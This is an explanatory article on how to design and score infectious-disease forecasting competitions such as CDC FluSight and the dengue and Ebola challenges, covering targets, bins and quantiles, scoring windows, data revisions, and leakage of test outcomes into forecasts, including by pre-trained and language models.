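In the first figures, week 52 falls below the baseline and breaks the run, so the season starts in week 1. Late reports then raise week 52 by a tenth of a percentage point, which moves the start three weeks earlier, to week 50. A team that had given 80% to weeks 52 to 2 and 5% to weeks 49 to 51 would drop from an excellent score to a poor one, even with credit for neighbouring weeks. The onset depends just as much on the baseline. If CDC had set it at 2.2%, the revised figures would put the onset in week 2.

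The example is fairly realistic, because the ILINet percentage usually rises and then dips around the end of the year. Onset was also hard to forecast in 2015–16, when only one of the 14 entries beat a forecast based on past seasons for the national onset week. That season started late, though, so the threshold is not the only possible reason.

### Choosing the bins

When forecasts assign probabilities to bins, the bins are part of the target. In 2015–16, FluSight divided the percentage of visits into 26 bins of half a percentage point, from 0% up to 13%, with one more bin for 13% and above. The highest national value of the previous few years was 7.7%, in the 2009–10 influenza pandemic, well below the top bin.

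An open-ended top bin hides how extreme an epidemic was, as San Juan's could have done for peak incidence. Suppose two teams each put 60% on the top bin, one because it expects 14% of visits and the other because it expects 25%. Their forecasts look identical and get the same score whichever value occurs, though 25% would mean far more patients. The organiser can add bins and start the top one higher, but the extra bins will stay almost empty in most seasons.

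Bin edges determine which probabilities users can calculate. With bins of 50 cases, a health department can find the probability of 300 or more cases by adding up the bins from 300 upward, but it can't find the probability of 320 or more because 320 falls inside a bin. The organiser should put an edge at any fixed threshold officials already use. Narrower bins help with other thresholds, but they lower each team's score by spreading its probability over more bins.

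Every possible value also needs exactly one bin. CDC counted a value of exactly 1.5% in the bin that starts at 1.5%. Johansson and colleagues describe the last bin for Iquitos's season total as more than 1,000 cases. If the bin below it ended at 999, a season of exactly 1,000 cases would have had no bin. The wording is probably just loose, but a team filling in the forecast template would need to know which bin includes 1,000.

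Quantiles avoid most of these problems. For 2025–26, CDC asked teams to give a probability for each possible peak week but to forecast peak incidence as quantiles. A team can set its upper quantile at any number of admissions, so high values aren't all grouped into a top bin.

### Why the rules come first

FluSight's 2015–16 season had seven targets for each of 11 locations, or 77 combinations. Eleven of the 14 entries had the best average score on at least one of them, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. If teams could have picked the measure of success after the season, most could have truthfully claimed a win. Organisers who enter their own forecasts, such as an ensemble, have the same temptation to choose a favourable measure.

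The German-Polish study shows how to guard against this. Bracher and colleagues put their protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. They then collected forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from 13 teams until 19 December, while a second wave spread through both countries. They had fixed the following in advance:

- The main score was the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Lower is better.
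- If a team skipped a forecast, it received the worst score that any other team got for the same target, so a team could not protect its average by sitting out the hard weeks.
- The main ensemble was the median of the submitted forecasts. Bracher and colleagues also tested a mean and a version that gave more weight to teams with good recent scores.

Their average scores for forecasts one week ahead show what the last of these choices prevented:

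| Weekly count | Median | Mean | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 8,094 | 10,677 | 9,358 |
| German deaths | 135 | 138 | 114 |
| Polish cases | 8,862 | 8,320 | 8,456 |
| Polish deaths | 148 | 163 | 153 |

The median ensemble was best for German cases and Polish deaths, the weighted ensemble for German deaths and the mean ensemble for Polish cases. Without a protocol, the organisers could have presented whichever ensemble looked best for each target as their method. Bracher and colleagues consider the differences minor, and ten weeks of data can't establish which method is better, so almost any choice would have seemed defensible.

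ECDC stopped publishing daily figures on 14 December, so for the last week of the study the organisers used figures from the national authorities, which had matched ECDC's until then. On 24 November, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Only two teams, both Polish, allowed for this in their forecasts.

Bracher and colleagues also made some choices later. They added two baselines after deciding that the original one, which repeats the latest weekly count, was too naive to be the only comparison. The protocol included forecasts up to four weeks ahead, but as governments tightened and changed restrictions, they concluded that cases were unpredictable beyond two weeks. They concentrated on the first two weeks and put the detailed results for the third and fourth in a supplement. That choice could flatter the forecasts, since almost none clearly beat the baseline on cases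 beyond one or two weeks. Readers can check this because the protocol is public and the longer-range results are available.

CDC fixed only some of its rules before the 2015–16 season. It chose in advance which version of the data would determine the outcomes, but it waited until the end of the season to decide which weeks of forecasts to score, aiming to include those most useful to officials. For example, it scored onset forecasts until six weeks after the season began. CDC could not have known the calendar weeks beforehand, but it could have published the six-week rule. Nothing suggests that the choice favoured anyone, but a team that disliked its ranking would still have had grounds to complain.

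### FluSight moves from outpatient visits to hospital admissions

FluSight's early targets were based on outpatient visits. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* describes how teams in 2018–19 were still forecasting the timing, intensity and near-term course of influenza-like illness. The COVID-19 pandemic then changed when people went to a doctor, and the new virus caused many of the same symptoms, so a rise in ILINet visits could now reflect influenza, COVID-19 or a change in patients' habits. Organisers could still have defined the peak exactly, but it would have been a poorer measure of influenza.

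During the pandemic, US health officials built a national reporting system to track COVID-19 in hospitals, and it also collected influenza admissions. In 2021–22, CDC made these admissions FluSight's replacement target, with teams forecasting weekly numbers one to four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) describes the main drawback, that teams had little past data for building their models.

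Peak week would have been an awkward target that first season because influenza came in two waves, one from November to January and another from February to June. Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until 2 February 2022, so comparing the waves would have meant comparing voluntary reports with compulsory ones. The data were also interrupted in 2024, when hospitals did not have to report from late April to the end of October.

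CDC accepted peak forecasts again in the 2025–26 season. Its main target was still weekly admissions, for the current week and the three after it. Below that it listed four others in order of priority:

1. the share of emergency department visits due to influenza
2. the probability that admissions would rise or fall, by a little or a lot
3. the peak week
4. the peak incidence

All the targets were optional, and the two peak targets came last. CDC justified the peak targets by saying that officials would find them intuitive and easy to act on. On 4 December 2026, its public page of admissions forecasts showed no forecast of the peak.

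The 2025–26 season also showed a limit of using a single peak as a target. Admissions peaked nationally at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). That was the influenza A peak. Influenza B peaked in March 2026, as a CDC scientist told IZ Summit Partners (2026), a group that promotes vaccination. Even a perfect forecast of the peak week would not have predicted the March wave. An organiser interested in both waves could set a separate target for each virus type, if the data source counts them separately.

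### Keeping a target or replacing it

A seasonal target supplies only one outcome per place per year, so comparing forecasters reliably takes many seasons with the same definition. Even a modest change to the rules can look like progress. CDC measured forecasts by their skill, which is roughly the probability that a forecast gave to the answers counted as correct. The median entry's skill on national forecasts one week ahead rose from 0.14 in 2014–15 to 0.66 in 2015–16. But CDC had also introduced narrower bins and started giving credit for neighbouring ones. Scored by the old rules, the 2015–16 forecasts had a median skill of 0.34. That is still a clear improvement, but more than half of the apparent gain came from the new rules.

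CDC could make this correction because each old bin was one percentage point wide and held exactly two of the new ones. An organiser who expects to change the bins should choose new ones that fit exactly inside the old ones. No such conversion exists between outpatient visits and hospital admissions, so results from before and after 2021 can't show whether influenza forecasts became more accurate, though they can show whether the same kinds of model tend to do well.

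Even so, CDC was right to switch from visits to hospital admissions. The meaning of the visit data had changed, so keeping the old target would have made seasons look more comparable than they were, and hospital planners need forecasts of admissions more than forecasts of visits. A new target that seems only slightly more useful is a much weaker reason to switch, because each change starts the record again. Organisers can also make comparisons across diseases possible by matching their targets. The *covid19 forecast hub* changed its targets to match FluSight's, so both now collect quantile forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for the same range of weeks.

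The break is smaller if the organiser collects forecasts of the likely replacement target before it is needed. CDC has done this with emergency department visits since the 2025–26 season. It said it would focus on hospital admissions at first, but wanted the second set of forecasts so that it could switch if the admissions data became unavailable or the admissions forecasts performed worse.

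## Collecting forecasts at set intervals and revising them

After defining the targets, an organiser decides what form the forecasts will take and how often teams will send new ones. Both choices limit what anyone can learn afterwards, because nobody can recover information the teams never submitted.

### Bins, quantiles and trajectories

Assigning a probability to each bin works well for targets with few possible answers, such as the peak week. Counts and percentages need many more bins, which quickly makes the files large. A weekly FluSight file covered seven targets in 11 places and had more than 8,000 rows, according to Reich and colleagues.

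Quantiles are a compact way to submit a forecast. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) describes how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 of them, from the 1% to the 99% level, for each place and each of the next four weeks. But two teams can submit the same 23 numbers and still disagree about how bad the worst 1% of outcomes might be. To score the hub's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) fills in the missing tails with an assumed curve. It also leaves out forecasts whose quantiles were out of order, for example, with a 60% quantile below the 55% one.

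Weekly forecasts in either format don't specify how the weeks depend on each other. Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance that a hospital's admissions will pass 300 in each of the next three weeks. The chance that they pass 300 at least once is 20% if they pass it in all three weeks or in none, 49% if the weeks are independent, and 60% if passing it in one week rules it out in the others. Admissions in nearby weeks tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably nearer 20%, but the submitted forecasts are consistent with all three. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many forecasts of the whole path share the same weekly distributions but give different probabilities for totals, maxima and threshold crossings.

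Sampled trajectories avoid this problem. A trajectory is one possible week-by-week course of the epidemic, and each team submits many of them. The hospital can count the trajectories in which admissions pass 300. The same set also gives the peak week, the peak height, the season total and the quantiles for any single week, so these forecasts can't contradict one another. Reconstructing trajectories from weekly quantiles requires assuming how the weeks depend on each other.

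An organiser who asks for samples still has to specify whether each one links weeks, places, both or neither. These are the four options listed in hubdocs' *Model output*, a guide for people who run forecast hubs. A sample that links neither offers little that quantiles don't. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a current project in which teams estimate the share of infections due to each coronavirus variant. The project collects 100 samples per team and allows them to link dates and places but doesn't require it. A hundred samples describe rare outcomes crudely. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from all 100 about 61% of the time.

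### How often to ask

CDC's first influenza challenge collected forecasts every two weeks, and the dengue competition collected them every four. FluSight moved to a weekly schedule, with 33 rounds a season by 2017–18. Weekly rounds suit short-term targets, which expire quickly, and match the weekly publication of the data.

Forecasts every four weeks are enough to follow a seasonal target through the year, but they can hide differences between methods around the peak. If no forecast falls due in between, a method that detects the peak one week after it happens may look identical to one that takes three weeks. More frequent rounds mean more work for the teams, and organisers have to decide how to treat a missed round. Under the FluSight rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a missing or incomplete forecast scored −10. A team that averaged −1.0 over 32 weeks and missed the 33rd would drop to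 −1.27, as if its typical probability for the correct answer had fallen from 37% to 28%. A weekly schedule with that penalty partly rewards teams for having someone available every week of the winter.

### Reading a skill curve

Repeated forecasts of one peak record how a method's probabilities changed as the season unfolded, but they are all scored against the same outcome. A skill curve plots the average score against the forecast date, showing how early a method becomes informative.

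Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) published such a curve for the 2017–18 season in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*. It plots the average probability that an ensemble of 21 models, built by four research teams before the season began, assigned to the answers CDC counted as correct. For the height of the peak, CDC accepted anything within half a percentage point of the actual value. The probabilities were 5%, 6% and 5% at six, five and four weeks before the peak, and above 70% from the peak week onward.

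By then FluSight had 131 bins for peak height, and about 11 of them counted as correct, so a forecast that gave every bin the same probability would have scored about 8%. A month before the peak, the ensemble did worse than that on peak height, although it beat all its component models over the season as a whole. The season was one of the largest on record, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% higher than any before it. The ensemble's early forecasts had been better in previous seasons.

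The horizontal axis counts weeks from the peak, which nobody could do until the season was over, so an official reading the forecast in January did not know whether the peak was four weeks away or already happening. The jump to 70% means that the ensemble quickly detected a peak when one arrived, which is useful, but it gave little warning. Other influenza models behaved similarly. In the seven earlier seasons, one week before the peak, only three of 22 models assigned at least 30% probability to the peak falling within one week of the correct week, while 14 did so once it arrived.

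To check whether a method narrows its forecasts at the right speed, an organiser can group the forecasts by when in the season teams made them and see how often outcomes fall inside each group's intervals. A curve of average scores doesn't show this directly. About half of the outcomes should fall inside the 50% intervals in both week 8 and week 32. If only 30% do in week 8, the method narrowed its intervals too early, as Team B did with the peak week in Iquitos. If 80% do in week 32, it narrowed them too slowly as new data arrived.

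Checking whether forecasts are too narrow or too wide takes many seasons. The 2017–18 ensemble's forecasts of that season's peak were somewhat too narrow, although its forecasts for the previous seven seasons had often been too wide.

### Today's probability and the next one

To be consistent, a forecaster's current probability for an event should also equal the average of the probabilities they expect to state later. Suppose a team gives a 40% chance that the season total will pass 5,000 cases, and expects next month's data to move its forecast to either 70% or 10%, with equal chances. The average is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the forecast is consistent. If the team is certain that it will say 60% next month, it should say 60% now, because it already has the reason for the change.

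The rule follows from calibration. The team might forecast 40% on 100 occasions. On 50 of them it later raises the forecast to 70%, and the event happens 35 times. On the other 50 it lowers the forecast to 10%, and the event happens five times. That makes 40 events in 100, as the first forecast implied. If the team had raised all 100 forecasts to 60%, and 60 events had followed, the original 40% would have been too low.

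A single rise doesn't break the rule. For example, Team B's increase from 15% to 24% for one Iquitos season total may have been as likely as a fall when the team made its first forecast. The evidence of a fault is a predictable pattern over many sequences, such as probabilities that tend to keep rising once they start. The economist William Nordhaus developed this test for forecasts of single numbers. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) explain in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a good forecaster's revisions should average zero and be uncorrelated with one another.

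The size of the revisions gives a check on overreaction. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) shows that the squared changes in the probability, including the final jump to 1 or 0 when the outcome is known, should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. This is because the outcome has variance p(1 − p) and the changes are uncorrelated, so their squares add up to that variance on average. For a first forecast of 40%, the total should average 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

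Three hypothetical teams each start by forecasting a 40% chance of an event. News then arrives that is equally likely to be good or bad, after which the event's true chance is either 70% or 10%.

| Team | After good news | After bad news | Average total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Consistent | 70% | 10% | 0.24 |
| Excitable | 78% | 2% | 0.30 |

All three teams' second forecasts average 40%, so comparing the first and second forecasts would not distinguish the teams. The squared movement does, because it includes the step to the outcome. Foster and Stine report that, in their experience, totals are more often too high than too low. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, express the same idea in terms of certainty: people who learn from evidence should, on average, become more certain in step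 with how much they change their minds. Someone who swings back and forth but remains unsure is probably overreacting.

These checks don't measure whether forecasts are useful. A team that says 40% until the outcome is known also averages 0.24 if it is calibrated, even though its forecasts never respond to the season, so an organiser needs the skill curve as well. The checks also need many independent sequences, and eight location-seasons are too few to distinguish a team that overreacts from one that is unlucky. Wilkinson and Ferro offer what they say is the first formal statistical test for full probability forecasts, but it doesn't make up for a lack of seasons.

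### Late forecasts and scoring windows

A season's total is easier to forecast late in the season, when most cases have already been counted. If San Juan has reported 1,100 cases by week 40, the total can't fall in the lowest bin and is unlikely to reach the higher ones, since few cases usually occur in the remaining weeks. Even a method with no model of dengue can then put nearly all its probability on 1,000 to 1,999 and score close to zero, the best possible score.

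Averaging scores over the whole season makes every team look better and narrows the differences between teams. Suppose two dengue teams both average −0.1 on the six forecasts from week 28 onward, but one averages −1.6 and the other −2.2 on the seven forecasts from week 0 to week 24. The gap between them is 0.6 in the early forecasts but only 0.32 over all 13.

A scoring window limits the average to the forecasts that matter most. The dengue organisers chose a fixed window, weeks 0 to 24, which is simple to announce in advance. FluSight tied its windows to the course of each region's season:

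- Forecasts of the onset counted until six weeks after it occurred.
- Forecasts of the peak week and peak height counted until influenza-like illness fell below the regional baseline for the last time.
- Short-term forecasts counted from four weeks before the onset until three weeks after that last fall below the baseline.
- If a season had no onset, every week counted.

Windows of this kind follow an early or late season better than a fixed window does. Their main weakness is the rule for the peak, which includes all the weeks between the peak and the end of the season. In more than half the regions in 2017–18, the average probability given to the correct peak week stayed above 75% in every week after the peak. A region whose epidemic declines slowly has more of these easy forecasts, which improves its average score.

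The window also affects comparisons with a baseline. Reich and colleagues compared their 22 influenza models with a historical average that never changed during the season. The models improved on it by a larger factor for seasonal targets than for short-term ones. Part of that advantage must come from the weeks after the peak, when updated models could use data showing that the peak had passed and the historical average could not. A baseline that at least removes outcomes the data have already ruled out would be fairer.

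Late forecasts can still be useful. Weekly counts vary so much that people often can't tell whether an epidemic has peaked, and Johansson and colleagues suggest that models that score well from mid-season onward could help officials understand the current situation. Organisers can report scores for the early and late periods separately.

### Seasonal and short-term targets

A short-term target moves forward with each round. "One week ahead" means the week ending 12 December in one weekly round and the week ending 19 December in the next. Wilkinson and Ferro call a series of such forecasts a rolling-event sequence, and repeated forecasts of one peak a fixed-event sequence.

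A rolling target has a new outcome every week, so 33 rounds give 33 outcomes for each place, although neighbouring weeks are similar. Forecasts don't get steadily easier as the season goes on, because each is made the same length of time before its outcome. Quiet weeks are still easy to forecast because the count hardly changes, so it makes sense that FluSight's window leaves out most of them.

The consistency rule doesn't apply from one round of a rolling target to the next, because each round's forecast concerns a different week. In November, a team may give a 10% chance that the share of visits for influenza-like illness will pass 5% next week, and expect to give 60% in January. But a competition that asks for forecasts one to four weeks ahead also collects four successive forecasts for each week. For the week ending 19 December, one round provides the four-weeks-ahead forecast, the next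 provides the three-weeks-ahead forecast, and so on. An organiser can check each of these sequences for predictable drift and overreaction, and there are many more of them than there are peaks.

### When the counts change

In a live competition, forecasters know only an early version of the counts up to the forecast date, not the final counts assumed in the examples so far. CDC revises earlier ILINet figures every week and finishes several weeks after the season ends, according to *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (2019).

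In their seven-season comparison, Reich and colleagues found that about 10% of the ILINet percentages eventually changed by more than half a percentage point. The share was more than 50% in Region 9, which includes California, but less than 1% in Region 5, which includes Illinois.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how the scores of the four best non-ensemble models changed with the error in the first published figure. They held the model, the target and the week of the year constant, and used forecasts whose first figure was within half a point of the final one as the baseline. The score was again the probability the model gave to the correct answers.

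| First published figure | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.5 points too low | −0.29 | −0.39 to −0.19 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 points too high | −0.24 | −0.29 to −0.19 |

A loss of 0.29 would turn a 50% forecast into a 21% one, but errors this large are rare, and revisions may not explain all of the estimated loss. The regression has no term for region, so if Region 9 was hard to forecast for other reasons, some of that difficulty would appear as an effect of bad data. Revisions still seem likely to account for most of the loss, since a short-term forecast that starts three points too low has little chance of landing within half a point of the final value.

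Data revisions can also make a seasonal forecast swing. In early 2016, the data for Region 2 (New York and New Jersey) put the season's onset in week 2. Revisions around week 12 moved it to week 51 of 2015, and another in week 21 moved it to week 4. Data like these made some models highly confident in an onset week that later turned out to be wrong. By the rule for squared movement, a team that is 95% sure should expect a total of only 0.0475 on average, but a fall from 95% to 5% adds 0.81. A method that treats the latest counts as final will seem to overreact because it ignores one of the main sources of uncertainty.

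### Forecasting the revision

Nowcasting means estimating what the latest counts will be once all the reports have arrived. In *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022) compare several ways of doing this, starting from the share of eventual cases that usually appears in the first report. That share was roughly 70–90% for influenza-like illness in the US and about 5% for dengue in Puerto Rico, where most of the remaining cases were reported over the next six weeks.

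The simplest correction is to divide the reported count by the share of cases expected to have been reported so far. If the first report contains 12 dengue cases and the expected share is 5%, the estimate is 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240. But if the actual share that week is 8%, the estimate should be 150. Dividing also gives a single number, with no measure of its uncertainty.

Beesley and colleagues therefore also draw many possible final counts at random, run the forecasting model on each and combine the results. The draws come from a bell-shaped curve centred on the rescaled count, cut off so that they can't fall below the cases already reported. With N cases reported and an expected share π below 1, the variance before the cut-off is N(1 − π)/π². The 12 dengue cases give an estimate of 240 with a standard deviation of about 68. That is far less certain than the same estimate based on 192 reported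 cases at a share of 80%, which has a standard deviation of only about 8.

Another method leaves the reported counts alone and builds the expected share into the forecasting model. Teams can also drop the most recent weeks or use other data that arrive sooner. Columbia University's team estimated the latest influenza figures from Google searches. Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) studied the effect in the 2016–17 season in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*. Reich and colleagues estimated that forecast quality improved by about 7%.

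Beesley and colleagues found that correcting for reporting delays almost always improved accuracy and made the prediction intervals contain the outcome more often. However, the correction depends on past reporting being a good guide to current reporting. Revisions can also lower counts. In Vermont in 2017–18, the reported number of influenza-like illnesses was often revised down over the following weeks because some early reports were removed. In Germany, every data source in a 2024–25 forecasting project was subject to revision, so the teams added a nowcasting step to their forecasting models. Schienle (2026) reports that the nowcasts were good overall, but that some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break, when reporting probably didn't follow the pattern the models had learned.

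### Which version of the data decides

Organisers normally score forecasts against a late version of the data because it is closest to what happened. CDC used the ILINet figures available in week 28. Reich and colleagues used the figures available on 27 September 2017 for all seven seasons of their comparison. Scoring against the first published figures would give results sooner, but it would reward teams for predicting reporting errors that don't matter to public health. Scoring against a late version requires teams to forecast the revisions as well as the epidemic, which is what officials who use the forecasts need.

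The organiser should also keep every earlier version of the counts. A retrospective competition can reproduce the difficulty of live forecasting only if teams receive the counts as they stood on each forecast date. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group runs a public archive that provides ILINet data in this form from the 2014–15 season onward. Such records were not reliably available for the four earlier seasons in Reich and colleagues' comparison, so the teams could only try to use what forecasters would have known at the time. Their scores for those seasons may be somewhat too good.

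## Keeping the test seasons unseen

Organisers can keep outcomes from influencing forecasts by withholding data from past seasons, collecting forecasts while a season is in progress, or simulating an epidemic that nobody has seen.

Testing forecasts on past seasons is the fastest way to gather evidence. Within two weeks, the dengue organisers collected forecasts for four test seasons in each of two cities. If they had begun live forecasting for San Juan in 2015 instead, the fourth season would have ended in spring 2019. But the outcomes of past seasons are already in files, publications and people's memories, and can leak into the forecasts.

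Forecasters cannot have seen the outcome of a live season, but a season comes only once a year and may bring few cases, as the 2020–21 influenza season did. Live competitions are also hardest to arrange for sudden outbreaks, when forecasts may matter most. Organisers usually choose seasonal diseases because of this difficulty, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*. By the time researchers set up the Ebola challenge in June 2015, the West African epidemic had ended in most places, so they simulated outbreaks instead.

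Organisers can use a simulator to produce as many epidemics as they like, of any severity. However, a method may score well only because its assumptions match the simulator's.

### How outcomes leak into retrospective forecasts

The most obvious way for test data to leak into a forecast is through a data file that runs past the forecast date. Suppose a team has the whole season's data and must forecast from week 12. Its program must ignore every later value, but it can use them by accident. If it first divides each count by the season's highest count, week 12's 40 cases might become 0.10, which reveals that the peak will be 400.

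A second route is tuning a model on the test seasons. A team might build 20 versions, score them all on those seasons and submit the best. If the versions are equally good and luck typically moves each one's average score up or down by 0.2, independently of the others, the best of the 20 will look about 0.37 better than it really is. Versions of one model tend to be lucky in the same seasons, so the overstatement would be smaller in practice. The same bias builds up slowly when many researchers reuse a public dataset and publish mainly the methods that do well on it.

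Data revisions are a third way for information from the test seasons to leak into forecasts. Suppose a state first reports 200 hospital admissions and later corrects the figure to 300, and the next week's final count is 310. A live team that uses the latest count as its forecast for the next week would predict 200 and miss by 110, while a team using the same method on the final data would predict 300 and miss by 10.

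Finally, modellers may remember a well-known epidemic from the test seasons even if they never see the data. Johansson and colleagues cite a 2013 journal article on Puerto Rico's 2010 dengue epidemic, which fell within two of the competition's four test seasons. A modeller who had read it could have favoured methods that allow for large epidemics, perhaps without realising why.

### What the dengue organisers relied on

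The dengue organisers relied on the teams' assurances, a model fixed in advance and a two-week deadline. They also barred teams from using other dengue data from the two cities or nearby places unless every participant had access to it. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that the project "was not truly prospective".

These safeguards made leakage harder but couldn't exclude it. The test file contained the answers, and two weeks was long enough to score a model, adjust it and score it again. Teams had already submitted forecasts for the training seasons, which gave the organisers a record of each model, but a team might still change a setting and consider it "the same model". A team's promise could not prevent mistakes like the rescaled counts, and the ban on outside data did not cover what people remembered.

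Widespread leakage seems unlikely because most early-season forecasts scored no better than the null model, and teams that knew the answers should have beaten it easily. A small advantage for one team would be much harder to detect and could have decided the closest results.

The organisers could have released the data in instalments, collecting each forecast before sending the next instalment. With 13 forecast dates in each of four seasons, this would have taken 52 rounds, or more than seven weeks at one round a day. Alternatively, they could have run the teams' programs themselves on data the teams never received. This would have kept the test data completely hidden, but every team would have had to hand over working code, and it would have ruled out methods that depend on a person's judgement each week.

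### The simulated Ebola challenge

The Ebola challenge's organisers released the data in instalments, with four weeks between rounds. Each release came with a situation report like those that health agencies issue in an emergency. Of the five forecast points in each simulated outbreak, two usually fell while cases were rising, one near the peak and two while cases were falling. Teams could see graphs of the combined results but not one another's forecasts. They didn't know what control measures the simulation included or when these would start.

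The data became sparser and noisier from the first outbreak to the third. They were also poor in the fourth, the only one that control measures failed to stop. The table shows the average error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead, as a percentage of the simulated count.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | 10% | 27% | 36% | 15% | 30% |
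| Median team | 24% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| Plain average of the teams | 13% | 39% | 51% | 16% | 30% |
| Weighted average of the teams | 9% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 27% |
| Time-series baseline | 31% | 37% | 124% | 35% | 57% |

Viboud and colleagues write that the weighted average, which gave more weight to teams that had been accurate at earlier points, always beat the individual models. Their figures support this for the four scenarios combined, but in scenarios 2 and 3 at least one team did better. The weights used only earlier results, but the organisers chose the weighting method after the challenge had ended, so that choice was not tested in the same way as the teams' forecasts.

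Models with more parameters were no more accurate. The two models that did best on average used only data from a short, recent part of the outbreak, so they could adapt when transmission changed. Forecasts of total cases had errors of 260–800% at the first forecast point, but by the second, just before the peak, most were within about 20%.

Weekly error in scenario 4 was low, probably because counts were large and mostly changed gradually, but most models wrongly predicted that the outbreak would peak during the exercise. Their median error on the timing of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other scenarios. The noise the organisers had added to the data created a false dip in cases shortly before the fourth forecast point. Most models treated it as a real fall in transmission, and none predicted the renewed rise. A health ministry that relied on those forecasts might have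 started closing treatment units while the epidemic was still growing.

#### What a known truth allowed

In a real epidemic, nobody could have been sure that the dip was false. The simulation also let the organisers check estimates of the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects), which is never known exactly in a real outbreak. They had set it between 1.5 and 1.6 at the start of every simulated outbreak, while the teams' first estimates ranged from 1.0 to 2.7.

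The organisers could also estimate how much of the error was unavoidable. A separate group, which did not know what noise had been added, fitted the simulator itself to the noisy data and used it to forecast. Its forecasts had an average error of 24%, compared with 27% for the weighted average. Better models could therefore have reduced the error only slightly, because most of what remained came from noisy data, chance and the difficulty of fitting any model. The comparison is inexact because this group knew the simulator's geographical structure but did not use the situation reports.

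The challenge could not measure the effect of noise alone, because the outbreaks differed in more than their data. Viboud and colleagues suggest giving teams the same outbreak with and without noise. Each scenario was also a single run of a simulator with random elements, so a method could do well by luck.

Simulated outcomes can leak too. The teams knew which published model had generated the outbreaks and had received practice data from it a month before the start. A team could have built a similar model, and one did enter a simulation that tracked individual people, but it finished in the middle of the field. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* later tested new methods on all four outbreaks and described the temporary downturn in the fourth, so anyone who uses the outbreaks now can know about it in advance.

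### New simulations for every test

Organisers can avoid reusing outbreaks by simulating new ones for each test. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does this to test language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. One of its simulators models the spread of a disease in regions of 5,000 people each. The language models received a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic and forecast how many more people would be infected by day 40 or day 60, with and without a vaccination campaign.

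The researchers then replayed each epidemic 1,000 times from day 20 with different random numbers. If infections pass some level in 300 replays, the true probability of passing it is about 30%. A forecast of 40% can then be compared with 30% instead of with a single outcome, which largely removes the luck that comes from having only one run per scenario.

The results also depend on the choice of simulator. In simulations without vaccination, 19 of the 24 language models beat a simple forecast based on the other simulated epidemics, but only seven beat a standard textbook calculation that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The calculation probably had an advantage because the simulated epidemics closely followed the same equations. It might do much worse in a real city, where people change their behaviour and reports arrive late.

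### Models trained on the past

Even if organizers withhold a season from the teams, it may be in the data used to train a pre-trained forecasting model, which its developers have already trained on a large collection of data. Teams can apply such a model to a new disease or country without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

*Chronos-2* (2026) compares such a model with the combined forecast of RespiCast, a European hub for respiratory diseases. The model did better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. The value of such a result depends on whether the test weeks came after the model's training data ended, and on whether the model received early or final counts. Competitions face the same questions. Coelho (2025), in *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*, lists an earlier Chronos model among the 15 that qualified for the final analysis of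 Brazil's dengue competition. The organisers excluded three others for methodological problems.

A pre-trained model's training data can reveal the outcome of a test season indirectly. A developer might leave out San Juan's dengue counts but include Puerto Rico's, which rose and fell with them. Removing every related series is difficult, since rainfall, internet searches and counts from nearby cities can all contain information about the same epidemic. Data from the 2015 dengue competition's test seasons have been public for years, so many pre-trained models may already have been trained on them.

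#### Language models

The problem is worse for language models because they learn from news and research papers as well as data. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's parameters may already store the outcomes of past events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test these models on past events and found several sources of error that also matter for epidemic forecasting.

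The stated training cutoff is the date after which a developer says a model has no information. Developers publish it to help users, not to guarantee a clean test, and later training can add newer information. When Paleka and colleagues told an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, it gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, which officials had announced on 8 November. They add that this may not be leakage, since in October people were already discussing a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date.

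Internet search is another source of error. Search engines can restrict results to an earlier period, but publishers update old pages, and the engines still rank results by what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently. A forecaster using that search in a test that simulates 2018 would have received a hint about the later debate over the origin of COVID-19.

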